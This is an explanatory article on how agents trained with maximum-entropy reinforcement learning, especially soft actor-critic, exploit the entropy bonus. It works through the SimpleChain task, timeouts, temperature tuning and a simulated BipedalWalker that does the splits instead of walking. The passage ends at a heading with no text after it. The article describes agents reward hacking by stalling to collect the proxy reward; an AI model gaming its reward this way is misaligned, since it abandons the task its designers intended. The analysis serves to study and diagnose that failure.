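# How agents exploit the entropy bonus in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

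## How entropy becomes part of the reward

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (MaxEnt RL) is a family of methods for training software agents by trial and error. It rewards the agent both for doing its task and for acting randomly, with the randomness measured as entropy. Researchers added this entropy bonus because an agent that keeps trying different actions is less likely to settle early on a poor habit. In some tasks, though, an agent can get more total reward by staying where it can act randomly than by finishing the task, and training then produces agents that stall, wander or keep to undemanding situations. Whether this can happen depends on where entropy enters the learning algorithm. Of the two possible places, only one lets an agent gain reward by heading for states where it will be able to act randomly.

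### Policies, returns and values

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number, called the reward, along with the next state. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state until the task ends or the trainers cut the run off. The return is the total reward from some step onwards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

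Many agents learn from an estimate of the return instead of waiting for the whole return. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in that state. A neural network called the critic learns these values by moving its estimate for the current step towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. A second network, the actor, holds the policy and shifts probability towards actions with high estimated value.

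### Measuring randomness

For a finite set of actions, the entropy of a policy in a state is

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a),$$

which is the form that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives. An agent that picks one of four moves with equal probability has an entropy of log 4, about 1.39. An agent that always makes the same move has an entropy of zero, and no policy over a finite set can go lower.

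Robot actions are mostly continuous quantities, such as the torque at a joint, so the policy is a probability density. Its entropy is the average of −log π(a|s) over actions sampled from the policy, as in *Bidirectional Soft Actor-Critic* (2025). If an action can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a uniform policy has density ½ throughout and entropy log 2, or about 0.69, which is the maximum for that interval. If the policy is instead uniform over a stretch 0.2 wide, its density there is 5 and its entropy is −log 5, or about −1.61. Entropy can be negative because a density can exceed one, so the entropy "bonus" can become a penalty for precise control. Entropy adds up over independent action dimensions, so a robot with six joints can reach 6 × 0.69, or about 4.2.

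### The maximum-entropy objective

The best-known MaxEnt algorithm for continuous control is soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced with the aim that an agent should "succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible". The policy is to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}_t\big)\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward at step t and $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the entropy of the policy in the state that the agent occupies at that step. The weight α is the temperature. As it approaches zero, the ordinary objective returns. Only the size of α relative to the task reward matters: multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the temperature by ten. A temperature that is harmless in one task may therefore swamp the reward in another.

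The sum runs over all steps of an episode, so the formula rewards entropy in states that the agent has yet to reach. SAC needs both of its networks to implement this.

### Entropy cost and entropy reward

SAC's actor update adjusts the policy in each state to raise the average of Q(s, a) plus α times the policy's entropy in that state, where α is the temperature. If the policy could take any shape, its action probabilities would become proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). If one action's value then exceeded another's by 0.5, the actor would be 1.6 times as likely to choose the better action at a temperature of 1, and about 12 times as likely at 0.2. The entropy term keeps the actor from putting all its probability on the action that currently has the highest value. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call this use of entropy the entropy cost.

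The critic's target contains entropy as well. Its ideal form is the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right], \qquad V(s') = \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[\,Q(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\,\right],$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ an action drawn there. On average the term −α log π(a′|s′) equals the weighted entropy at s′. The estimate Q(s′, a′) has in turn absorbed the entropy of the state after that, and so on, which is how entropy from far ahead works its way back into the value of a present action. The result is a soft value: expected task reward plus expected weighted entropy. Yu and colleagues call entropy in this role the entropy reward, or entropy bonus.

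An agent can plan to collect the entropy reward but not the entropy cost. The entropy cost depends on the policy's entropy in the present state, which is the same whichever action the agent draws, so it gives no reason to prefer an action for where it leads. The entropy reward includes the policy's entropy in the next state, which does depend on the action.

Suppose a robot can step onto open floor, where its policy is uniform (entropy 0.69), or onto a narrow ledge, where it must keep its single control within a band 0.2 wide (entropy −1.61). With a temperature of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the critic's target for the step onto the floor is higher by about 0.23 before any task reward is added. Over ten steps in each place, the difference grows to about 2.2, so a reward of 1 for reaching a goal at the far end of the ledge would not make up for it. If entropy is removed from the critic's target but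 kept in the actor's update, the step onto the ledge has the higher target.

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) made nearly the same distinction earlier, in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*. They compared the lost randomness to a penalty for "mental effort" and observed that the common form of entropy regularisation counts only the current effort, ignoring how an action changes the effort needed later. They called that form "naive" and the one with entropy in the return "proper". The labels are fair if the aim is to optimise J(π) faithfully, but they are a weaker guide to which form is better at getting tasks done.

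Two widely used algorithms normally have the cost alone. A3C, from Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, updates its policy along the gradient

$$\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,(R_t - V(s_t)) + \beta\,\nabla\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)).$$

Here the return R includes only task rewards, and entropy is a separate term with its own weight β. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice for training legged robots in simulation, also keeps entropy separate. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) adds the entropy bonus as its own term next to the policy and value losses, and the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) still puts it in the actor's objective. The word "bonus" is confusing because in PPO it refers to what Yu and colleagues call a "cost". A programmer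 can also move entropy into the returns of either method, as Schulman and colleagues did with A2C, a synchronous version of A3C. SAC includes both the entropy cost and the entropy reward by design.

In SAC's actor update, the Q-value of a clearly better action can dominate the entropy term, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions readers against thinking that SAC rewards random behaviour for its own sake. But the Q-value itself includes future entropy, so an action may be rated clearly better because it leads to states where the agent can keep acting randomly.

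### What happens when an episode stops

Programs for SAC write the critic's target with a flag d that equals 1 when the episode has terminated and 0 otherwise. In the pseudocode of ObjectRL's *Soft Actor-Critic (SAC)*, a software library's page on the algorithm, the target is

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\left(\min_{i=1,2} Q_i(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\right).$$

SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to reduce overestimation. The factor 1 − d multiplies both the next value and the entropy term, so both vanish at termination and the target is just the last reward. A robot therefore earns no more entropy bonus once an episode ends, whether it reached its goal or fell over.

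Trainers usually set a timeout, which stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, often 1,000, so that the agent sees varied situations. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argued that when the limit exists only to help training, the target should still include the estimated value of the next state, as if the episode had continued. In one of their tests, a simulated one-legged hopper trained this way with PPO, in episodes of only 200 steps, learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

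Careful SAC code now distinguishes timeouts from failures. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) adapted SAC to train seven kinds of legged robot in simulation and found that treating timeouts as failures biases the critic. It replaced 1 − d with a mask m = b + 1 − d, where d marks any end of an episode and b marks a timeout. The mask is 0 after a fall and 1 after a timeout. The program also stores the state just before the reset, so that each later update can recompute the soft value there with the current critic and policy.

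The mask applies to entropy just as it does to task reward. Suppose an agent acts uniformly on [−1, 1] forever, again with a temperature of 0.1 and γ = 0.99. Future entropy contributes about 6.9 to its target. That contribution drops to zero if the episode terminates, but remains in full if the episode reaches its time limit, even though the agent never takes those further steps. A time limit therefore doesn't make stalling less attractive to an agent whose critic handles timeouts correctly.

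Yu and colleagues use the term "reward inflation" for the resulting shift in the value of continuing an episode. Schulman and colleagues had earlier seen a similar effect on Atari games. Two versions of their soft Q-learning differed only by a constant in the reward, but their scores differed greatly because a positive constant encourages longer episodes.

### How SAC sets the temperature

Choosing α by hand is awkward, since the right value depends on the scale of the task reward and changes as the policy improves. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, therefore restated the problem. The agent should maximise task return alone, subject to a constraint that its average entropy stay at or above a chosen level, the target entropy $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$. The temperature then becomes the price attached to the constraint, and the program adjusts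 it by small steps of size λ:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \lambda\left(\mathcal{H}(\pi) - \bar{\mathcal{H}}\right).$$

The temperature α falls when the policy is more random than the target, which gives the task reward more weight, and rises when the policy is less random. Haarnoja and colleagues set the target at −1 for each action dimension. For actions between −1 and 1, that is the entropy of a uniform policy over a band about 0.37 wide, or 18 per cent of the range. An untrained policy is usually far more random than that, so α starts high and falls during training at a pace that depends on the step size λ.

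The entropy constraint applies to an average over states. Haarnoja and colleagues chose this so that a policy could explore where the best action is uncertain and be nearly deterministic where it is clear. But a policy can also raise its average entropy by spending more time in states where randomness does no harm.

### Why designers wanted the bonus

Researchers first used entropy to encourage exploration. Mnih and colleagues found that it discouraged their agents from converging too early on a suboptimal deterministic policy, and Haarnoja and colleagues reported faster learning with entropy in the objective. They also valued that a MaxEnt policy gives equal probability to actions that look equally good. Others have argued that entropy smooths the optimisation problem, making it easier for gradient methods to improve the policy.

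The remaining argument for rewarding entropy is that an agent trained with noise in its own actions should be more robust to surprises. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot on flat ground for about two hours. Without further training, it then walked up and down a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and went down steps. They had no comparison robot trained without entropy, so the test doesn't show whether entropy made the policy robust. Yu and colleagues later tested how much the benefits of maximum-entropy training depend on the entropy reward, and concluded that most of them come from the entropy term in the policy update alone.

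### In what sense this is reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. In a familiar case, a boat in a racing game circles to collect power-ups and never follows the track. In the paper's formal definition, a pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return on one and lowers it on the other.

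The designers deliberately included entropy in the objective, so an agent that stalls to collect it may be maximising exactly what they wrote. This still counts as exploitation because they did not want entropy for its own sake. The constrained version of SAC has task return as its only goal, and when Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated their trained agents, they switched off random sampling and used the average action. Task return therefore serves as the true reward, and the soft return is the proxy that training optimises.

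This definition is too weak to be very useful, because it makes MaxEnt RL hackable almost everywhere. A slightly noisier policy will nearly always gain entropy and lose a little task return, and designers accept some loss of return in exchange for exploration. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) has a stricter definition: the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and optimising it must break the correlation and leave the agent doing worse than that base policy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) likewise reserves the term for behaviour that maximises the proxy while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. The term therefore fits best when a policy gives up all or much of the task in exchange for entropy. Yu and colleagues use it in this way of a simulated robot that "hacks entropy bonuses".

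Wang and colleagues call the difference between the true reward and the proxy the proxy gap. In most cases of reward hacking, nobody can compute this gap because nobody has written down the true reward. With an entropy bonus, if one accepts the task reward as the true reward, the gap at each step is minus α times the entropy. Trainers can log it throughout training and shrink it by lowering the temperature α, though they then lose some of the exploration that the bonus was meant to provide.

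## A five-node chain that the agent refuses to finish

The smallest documented case of the exploit is SimpleChain, a task that Yu and colleagues built to isolate it. The task has five nodes in a row. The agent starts at the left end, and the episode terminates when it reaches the right end. Each step gives a reward of −0.05, so the best possible return is −0.2, from four steps to the right. If the agent never reaches the right end, the episode is cut off after 50 steps.

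The action is a single number between −1 and 1. Values below 0.8 move the agent left and the rest move it right, so nine tenths of the range leads away from the exit. At the left end, moving left leaves the agent in place.

A policy that is uniform over the whole action range has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. At a temperature of 0.2, this adds a bonus of about 0.14 per step. After the step penalty of 0.05, the agent still gains about 0.09 for each step it spends in the chain. The designers meant the penalty to make the agent exit quickly, but the entropy bonus outweighs it, so the agent is rewarded for staying.

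This is reward inflation at work, and Yu and colleagues warn that it can "obscure or completely change" the original task.

A temperature of 0.2 is ordinary; DI-engine, a public library of reinforcement learning algorithms, uses it as the default in its version of SAC. It is harmful in the chain because the step penalty is so small. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, the same bonus would leave a net loss of 0.36 per step, and the agent would still have an incentive to leave.

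### SACLite and SACZero

Yu and colleagues ran SAC against two variants of their own, with nine random seeds each. The variants update the actor exactly as SAC does and differ only in the critic's target. Write Q′ for the critic's estimate at the next state and action, and e for the entropy reward there, −α log π(a′|s′). For a step that does not terminate the episode, the three targets are:

$$\begin{aligned}
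\text{SAC:}\quad & y = r + \gamma\,(Q' + e)\\
\text{SACLite:}\quad & y = r + \gamma\,Q'\\
\text{SACZero:}\quad & y = r + \gamma\,(Q' + e - \bar e)
\end{aligned}$$

SACLite removes the entropy reward and keeps the entropy cost. SACZero subtracts ē, a running average of the entropy reward e, from e itself, so entropy adds to the value only in states where the policy is more random than usual. If the agent acts uniformly at random throughout the chain, e and ē are both about 0.14 and cancel, so each step again has a net reward of −0.05.

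With the temperature fixed at 0.2, SACLite and SACZero learned to leave the chain, but SAC did not. With an adjustable temperature, SAC also learned to leave, but more slowly than the other two because the temperature had to fall first. Yu and colleagues then kept the temperature adjustable but changed the chain so that reaching the right end no longer terminated the episode. In this version, SAC learned as fast as the other two.

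The third result is the most informative because removing termination eliminated SAC's handicap while hardly changing the difficulty of the task. The agent still has to find the same narrow band of actions to move right.

### Staying and leaving compared

The per-step sum of 0.09 shows the direction of the incentive but not its size. The remaining figures in this comparison are calculated from the rules of the chain with a discount factor of 0.99, not taken from Yu and colleagues.

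An agent that acts uniformly at random and never leaves collects 0.0886 a step forever, for a discounted total of 0.0886/0.01, or about 8.9. This is an upper bound, because a uniform policy occasionally reaches the exit by chance. An agent that walks straight to the exit has a task return of about −0.2. It must also keep its action within a band 0.2 wide at all four steps, where its entropy is log 0.2, or −1.61. At a temperature of 0.2, this entropy subtracts another 0.32 a step, so the soft value of leaving is about −1.5. The soft value of staying is therefore more than 10 higher, although the step penalties alone favour leaving by only 4.8.

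The 50-step limit barely changes this. Staying is still worth close to 8.9 if the programmer has the critic treat the limit as a timeout, and about 3.5 from the start of an episode if the programmer wrongly treats it as termination.

Staying stops paying when the bonus for a uniform policy no longer covers the step cost:

$$\alpha\log 2 < 0.05, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \alpha < 0.072.$$

At this temperature, the net reward for a uniformly random step is zero and every node has a soft value of zero. No action is better than any other, so the best policy is completely random. Above this temperature, the best policy avoids the exit. As the temperature falls below it, the policy begins to favor the exit, at first only slightly.

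To find out how slightly, one can solve for the policy with the highest soft value at each temperature. The best soft value of a state is α times the logarithm of the integral of exp(Q/α) over the actions. In the chain, a stretch of 1.8 leads left and a stretch of 0.2 leads right. Without discounting, and writing z(s) for exp(V(s)/α), the equation becomes linear:

$$z(s) = e^{-0.05/\alpha}\left(1.8\,z(\text{left}) + 0.2\,z(\text{right})\right), \qquad z(\text{exit}) = 1.$$

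The solution gives the probability of each move and from it the average time to reach the exit.

| Temperature | Net value of a uniform step | Average steps to exit under the best soft policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.089 | never leaves |
| 0.0721 | 0 | 9,220 |
| 0.07 | −0.001 | 51 |
| 0.06 | −0.008 | 11 |
| 0.05 | −0.015 | 6.9 |
| 0.02 | −0.036 | 4.2 |

Just below the threshold, the agent does better by leaving but takes about as long as the whole episode allows. Its behaviour begins to look like a solution of the task only at a temperature of around 0.05. With a discount of 0.99, the threshold is the same, but the agent takes longer to leave just below it because discounting limits how much it can lose by staying. A trainer should therefore not expect the agent to start leaving promptly as soon as the temperature falls below 0.072.

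### Poor exploration and a bad incentive

An agent may also fail to leave the chain because it has never found the exit, which is likely in SimpleChain. From the left end, a uniformly random policy needs 10 steps on average to advance by one node. The next advance takes 100 steps, because the agent keeps falling back and has to repeat earlier advances, and the two after that take 910 and 8,200. Reaching the exit therefore takes 9,220 steps on average, and only about one in 200 episodes of 50 steps gets there.

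SACLite and SACZero face the same long search and overcome it, so the length of the search alone cannot explain why SAC fails. Changing the action space also separates the two causes. If two buttons, one for left and one for right, replace the continuous action, the maximum entropy is still log 2, but a random agent reaches the exit after 20 steps on average, well within the limit, so exploration is no longer difficult. At a temperature of 0.2, however, the best soft policy still avoids the exit. It presses both buttons at random further back, presses left when it is next to the exit, and gains about 0.076 a step for as long as it stays away.

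In the original chain, the incentive probably also makes exploration worse. A new critic gives all actions values near zero. Under SACLite, the values of the leftward moves that the agent keeps making fall towards −5, the value of losing 0.05 a step forever. The rightward moves it has rarely tried then have higher values, so the actor shifts towards them. Under SAC at a temperature of 0.2, the values of the familiar moves rise towards 8.7 instead, so the actor increasingly favours them over moves it has rarely tried.

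One could test the incentive separately from exploration by starting SAC from a policy that already walks to the exit. The soft values imply that SAC would unlearn this policy, whereas SAC should keep it if exploration were the only problem. At a temperature of 0.2, the best soft policy, when next to the exit, takes the final step with a probability of about one in 10²⁰.

### A payment for surviving and a charge for precision

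The chain depends on two separate effects of entropy, and a short identity pulls them apart. Let |A| be the size of the action range: its width for a single continuous action, the product of the widths for several, or the number of actions if there are finitely many. The uniform policy u has density 1/|A| everywhere. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from u, a standard measure of how far a policy has moved away from it, is

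$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,u) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{1/|A|}\right] = \log|A| - \mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

Rearranged, this gives

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi) = \alpha\log|A| \;-\; \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,u).$$

The first term adds the same reward for every step the agent survives, regardless of the policy or the state. The second term is never positive, because a divergence cannot be negative. It is zero for a uniform policy and decreases as the policy becomes more deterministic.

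In the chain at a temperature of 0.2, an agent that acts uniformly at random over the full range receives an entropy bonus of 0.14 a step. Restricting its actions to the tenth of the range that leads right lowers the bonus by 0.2 × log 10, or 0.46, to the −0.32 a step that made leaving so unfavorable.

The constant bonus per step is the main reason the agent never finishes. If we subtract it and keep the penalty for acting less randomly, the linear equation for the chain has the same form, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 1.8 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.2, the best policy then leaves the chain after 7.7 steps on average, whereas with the bonus it never leaves. It still wastes some of those 7.7 steps because of the penalty.

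Some theoretical work leaves out the constant per-step bonus. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) defines the regularised objective as the task reward minus a weighted divergence from a reference policy, and still calls this entropy regularisation. If the reference policy is uniform, this objective differs from SAC's only by that bonus. The two objectives have the same best policy in a task that never ends, but in the chain, the agent finishes under Müller and Cayci's objective and not under SAC's. A theorem about "entropy-regularised" learning may therefore not carry over to an implementation that includes the bonus.

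### Why a constant matters only where episodes can end

Suppose an episode lasts T steps. The fixed payments add up to

$$\alpha\log|A|\left(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\right) = \alpha\log|A|\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If no policy can end the episode, T is infinite for all of them and every policy receives the same total, which is about 13.9 for the chain at a temperature of 0.2. Adding the same amount to every policy's value cannot change which policy is best.

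Once termination is possible, the agent's actions determine T. Leaving SimpleChain in four steps earns 0.5 in fixed bonuses, while staying earns 13.9. That difference of 13.3 far exceeds the 4.8 advantage that the step penalties give to leaving. It also explains why SAC recovered when Yu and colleagues removed termination from the chain.

Researchers had met the same problem, without an entropy bonus, in adversarial imitation learning. There, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent earns reward by looking like the expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that programs implicitly assign zero reward to everything after the end of an episode. One common formula for the learned reward is always positive, so an agent can earn more by looping near the expert's path than by completing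 the task. Another is always negative, which rewards the agent for ending the episode quickly.

Their example has only three states. The expert goes from the first state to the second and from there to the goal. An imitator can instead step back from the second state to the first and repeat the opening move before finishing. The step back earns nothing, because the expert never makes it, but the repeated move earns its reward a second time. At a discount of 0.99, the detour is worse than the expert's path only if the reward for the opening move is less than about 2 per cent of the reward for the final one. With a fully trained discriminator it is about 63 per cent, so the imitator gets more reward by taking the detour.

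*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the first of these tendencies survival bias and the second termination bias, and traces both to the implicit zero reward at the end of an episode. The fixed part of the entropy reward creates a survival bias when log|A| is positive. In adversarial imitation learning, the learned reward varies with the discriminator's output at every step, whereas the fixed entropy reward can be calculated before training if the temperature and action range are known.

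### The break-even condition

The comparison in the chain extends to any task where an agent can remain in some undemanding situation indefinitely. Let r be the task reward per step in that situation, H the policy's entropy there, and F the soft value of going off to finish the task. Staying is worth (r + αH)/(1 − γ), so stalling pays when

$$r + \alpha H > (1-\gamma)\,F.$$

The right-hand side expresses the value of finishing as an equivalent reward per step. At a discount of 0.99, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal is equivalent to receiving only 0.01 on every step. If waiting carries no task penalty and the agent can act uniformly on [−1, 1] while it waits, a temperature of 0.015 is enough to make waiting better than an immediate reward of 1, because the small bonus from each step accumulates.

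Stalling becomes more attractive with a discount factor closer to one, a larger action space, or a finishing route that needs precision. A larger action space has this effect because entropy adds up over independent controls. At the same temperature, a robot with six controls, each ranging over [−1, 1], receives six times the entropy bonus of a robot with one. A route that needs precision lowers F because the agent incurs an entropy penalty for precise actions on its way to the goal.

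Step costs offset the incentive to stay more efficiently than a reward at the exit does. In SimpleChain at a temperature of 0.2, raising the step cost from 0.05 to 0.14 would remove the gain from staying, while the exit reward would have to be about 10.6 for a direct walk to the exit to match staying. But either way, the designers would be changing the task reward to suit a parameter of the learning algorithm.

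The condition assumes that the stalling policy can stay random without risk of ending the episode. This is nearly true in SimpleChain, where random actions push the agent away from the exit. But a robot balancing on one leg cannot act uniformly at random for long without falling, and a fall ends the entropy bonus. For the robot, H must be the entropy the policy can maintain while staying upright, which may be far below log|A|.

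### How much task return can be lost

For a finite set of actions, theory gives a limit on the damage. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, states it in this form, with A now standing for the number of actions:

$$V^{\pi_\alpha} \;\ge\; V^{*} - \frac{\alpha\log A}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here V* is the best possible task return, and the left-hand side is the task return of the policy that maximizes soft value, which counts entropy as reward. Entropy over a finite set of A actions lies between zero and log A, so the total entropy reward lies between zero and α log A/(1 − γ). The policy that is best for the task therefore has a soft value of at least V*, and so does the policy that maximizes soft value. At most α log A/(1 − γ) of the latter policy's soft value comes from entropy, so its task return is at least V* − α log A/(1 − γ).

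For episodes of a fixed length H, a proof in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the corresponding limit, αH log A.

The guarantee is correct but too loose to be useful for the chain. In the two-button version, at a temperature of 0.2 and a discount of 0.99, it limits the policy's loss to 13.9, but even the worst possible behaviour, staying forever, loses only 4.8. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 0.1 would require a temperature of about 0.0014, which is 50 times below the point at which stalling stops being advantageous. The guarantee also assumes that entropy is never negative, so it doesn't apply as it stands to continuous actions, where a precise policy that is best for the task can have a soft value far below V*.

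At low temperatures the loss is much smaller than the limit. Müller and Cayci proved that it shrinks exponentially in 1/α as the temperature α falls, at a rate that depends on the problem, and they gave a lower bound that matches up to a polynomial factor. The earlier analysis had shown only that the loss is at most proportional to α.

SimpleChain shows the same pattern, although its actions are continuous and the calculation leaves out discounting. At a temperature of 0.02, the best soft policy wastes 0.19 steps on average. At 0.01 it wastes about 0.012, so halving the temperature cuts the waste to about a fifteenth rather than a half. Raising the temperature from 0.07 to 0.2 turns an agent that is slow to leave into one that never leaves. A trainer who finds the bonus harmless at one temperature therefore has little basis for predicting its effect at three times that temperature.

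### Loops without a discount

With discounting, the value of staying in the chain is finite. Without it, an agent that gains 0.09 a step can collect an unlimited amount, so the soft value of the chain is infinite. The linear equation also breaks down at the break-even temperature of 0.072. Its solution grows without limit as the temperature rises toward that value, and no valid solution exists above it.

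Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this problem while inferring taxi drivers' preferences from their routes. Their model gives every path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. It divides each exponential by the sum over all possible paths so that the probabilities add up to one. This sum always converges if rewards are discounted or the number of steps is limited. With an absorbing destination and no discount or step limit, it can diverge even when every reward is negative.

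This can happen because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. If a driver has k choices at each junction, there are about kⁿ paths of n steps. If each step carries a penalty c, each of these paths has a weight of exp(−cn). The total weight at length n is therefore (k e^{−c})ⁿ, which grows with n whenever log k exceeds c. Each long path then has little weight, but there are so many of them that they dominate the sum. With a temperature α in front of the logarithm, this is the same comparison that sets the chain's break-even point, where α log k equals the penalty for a step.

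Transport researchers use an equivalent equation in recursive logit, a model of how travellers choose routes one junction at a time. The value of a junction there is

$$V(s) = \mu\log\sum_{s'}\exp\!\left(\frac{v(s'\mid s)+V(s')}{\mu}\right),$$

where v is the utility of a stretch of road, usually negative, and μ plays the part of the temperature. The entropy enters through random variation in taste. Each option receives a random extra utility, freshly drawn at every visit, and the traveller picks the best total. More options mean a better expected maximum, so a model traveller who circles back to a junction profits from another draw.

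Loops are not harmful in themselves. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) works through a network with a cycle, and so with infinitely many paths, in which the value is still well defined. Whether the value is finite depends on how much a loop costs relative to the variety it offers. For example, if a junction has two lanes that lead back to it and one road to the destination, each with cost c, and μ = 1, the value is finite only if c exceeds log 2. At a cost of 1 the value is +0.33, so the model predicts a net benefit from a trip on which every step has a cost. At a cost of 0.5 the value is infinite.

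*Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* (Oyama, 2022) gives the general test for whether the value equation has a proper solution. Exponentiating the equation produces a linear system z = Mz + b, where M holds the exponentiated utilities of the individual moves. The system has a proper solution if the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below one. This is guaranteed when every row of M sums to less than one. In SimpleChain the row sum is 2e^{−0.05/α}, which reaches one when the temperature α is 0.072.

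Modellers had tried to ensure that the value exists by including only unpleasant features of roads, such as travel time, and by adding a large penalty for U-turns. Oyama notes that it can still fail to exist. He instead limits the number of choices a traveller can make before arriving. This let him estimate how much pedestrians like greenery along a street, a positive feature that had caused the standard model to break down. Tran, Mai and Ha (2025), in *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models*, describe standard estimation runs whose values still diverge to infinity. They avoid repeatedly calculating the values by solving for them and the model's parameters together.

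A discount factor below one or a limit on the number of steps also guarantees a finite value, but neither removes the incentive to stall. At a discount of 0.99, the chain has a soft value of about 8.9, and its best policy is still to stay. Route modellers notice the problem because their software fails, whereas in discounted reinforcement learning the software runs normally and returns a policy that stalls.

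In a related problem, where entropy is the only aim, there may be no best policy at all. Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, studied how unpredictable an agent's path through a set of states can be. In one of their examples, an agent can either remain in a state or leave it for good. If it leaves with probability δ at each step, it stays for 1/δ steps on average, and the entropy of its path is

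$$\frac{-(1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta)-\delta\log_2\delta}{\delta}.$$

This comes to 2 bits at δ = 0.5, 4.7 bits at 0.1 and 8.1 bits at 0.01, and it grows without limit as δ approaches zero. At δ = 0 it is zero, because an agent that is certain to stay is completely predictable. The agent can therefore always gain by making departure less likely, as long as departure remains possible.

SAC's bonus has no such drop because it measures randomness over actions, even when those actions all lead to the same place. At the left end of SimpleChain, every action below 0.8 leaves the agent where it is. An agent that chooses uniformly among those actions has an entropy of log 1.8, or 0.59, and gets most of the maximum bonus with no chance of moving.

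### Narrow action ranges reverse the sign

The fixed bonus α log|A| is positive only if the size of the action range is greater than one. If a control accepts values from −0.25 to 0.25, even a uniform policy has an entropy of log 0.5, or −0.69. At a temperature of 0.2, the entropy term lowers the agent's reward by at least 0.14 at every step, on top of any penalty from the task, until the episode terminates.

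If SimpleChain's action range were rescaled this way, the distortion would happen to help. The penalty per step would be 0.19 instead of 0.05, and the best soft policy would leave after 4.7 steps on average. The distortion does harm in tasks where the agent is supposed to keep going. For example, a balancing task might give a reward of 0.1 for every step the robot stays upright. With actions between −0.25 and 0.25, even a robot that could balance while moving at random would lose 0.04 per step. Balancing forever would be worth −3.9, while falling over at once would be worth close to zero. This is the termination bias that imitation learning researchers described, except that here entropy causes it.

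The sign can flip without any change to the physical task. If an engineer expresses the same motor command in different units, so that the range from −1 to 1 becomes −0.25 to 0.25, the entropy of every policy falls by log 4. At a temperature of 0.2, this lowers the entropy bonus at each step by 0.28, more than five times the step penalty in SimpleChain. The penalty for precision stays the same, because divergence from the uniform policy does not depend on units. Only the bonus for survival changes, and with several controls the changes add up.

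The reversal can also happen with a wide action range, because the total bonus includes the precision penalty. SAC's usual target entropy is −1 for each action dimension. Early in training, when the policy on [−1, 1] is nearly uniform, the bonus is positive and rewards the agent for prolonging an episode, which can create a survival bias. Once the policy has narrowed to its target entropy, the average bonus is negative and can create a termination bias, though usually at a much lower temperature.

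## A simulated walker that does the splits

Yu and colleagues built the chain to expose the exploit, but they also ran into it in BipedalWalker, a standard benchmark in which a simulated two-legged robot has to cross slightly uneven ground. The robot moves in two dimensions and has a motor at each hip and knee, so an action is four numbers between −1 and 1. According to the Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker*, the official description of the task, the robot earns at least 300 points for walking to the far end, loses 100 for falling, and loses a little at every step for using its motors. The episode ends when the robot's body touches the ground, when the robot passes the far end, or after 1,600 steps. For the version that Yu and colleagues used, Gym's *BipedalWalker v2* defines a solution as an average of 300 points over 100 consecutive episodes.

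They trained SAC with an adjustable temperature that started at 1. Soon after 1 million steps of experience, most episodes lasted the full 1,600 steps, but the robot was doing the splits and not advancing. A trainer who watched only the episode lengths might have mistaken this for progress, since an untrained robot soon falls over. By about 1.2 million steps the entropy bonus had decayed, but the policy was still recovering at 2 million.

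### Why the splits pay

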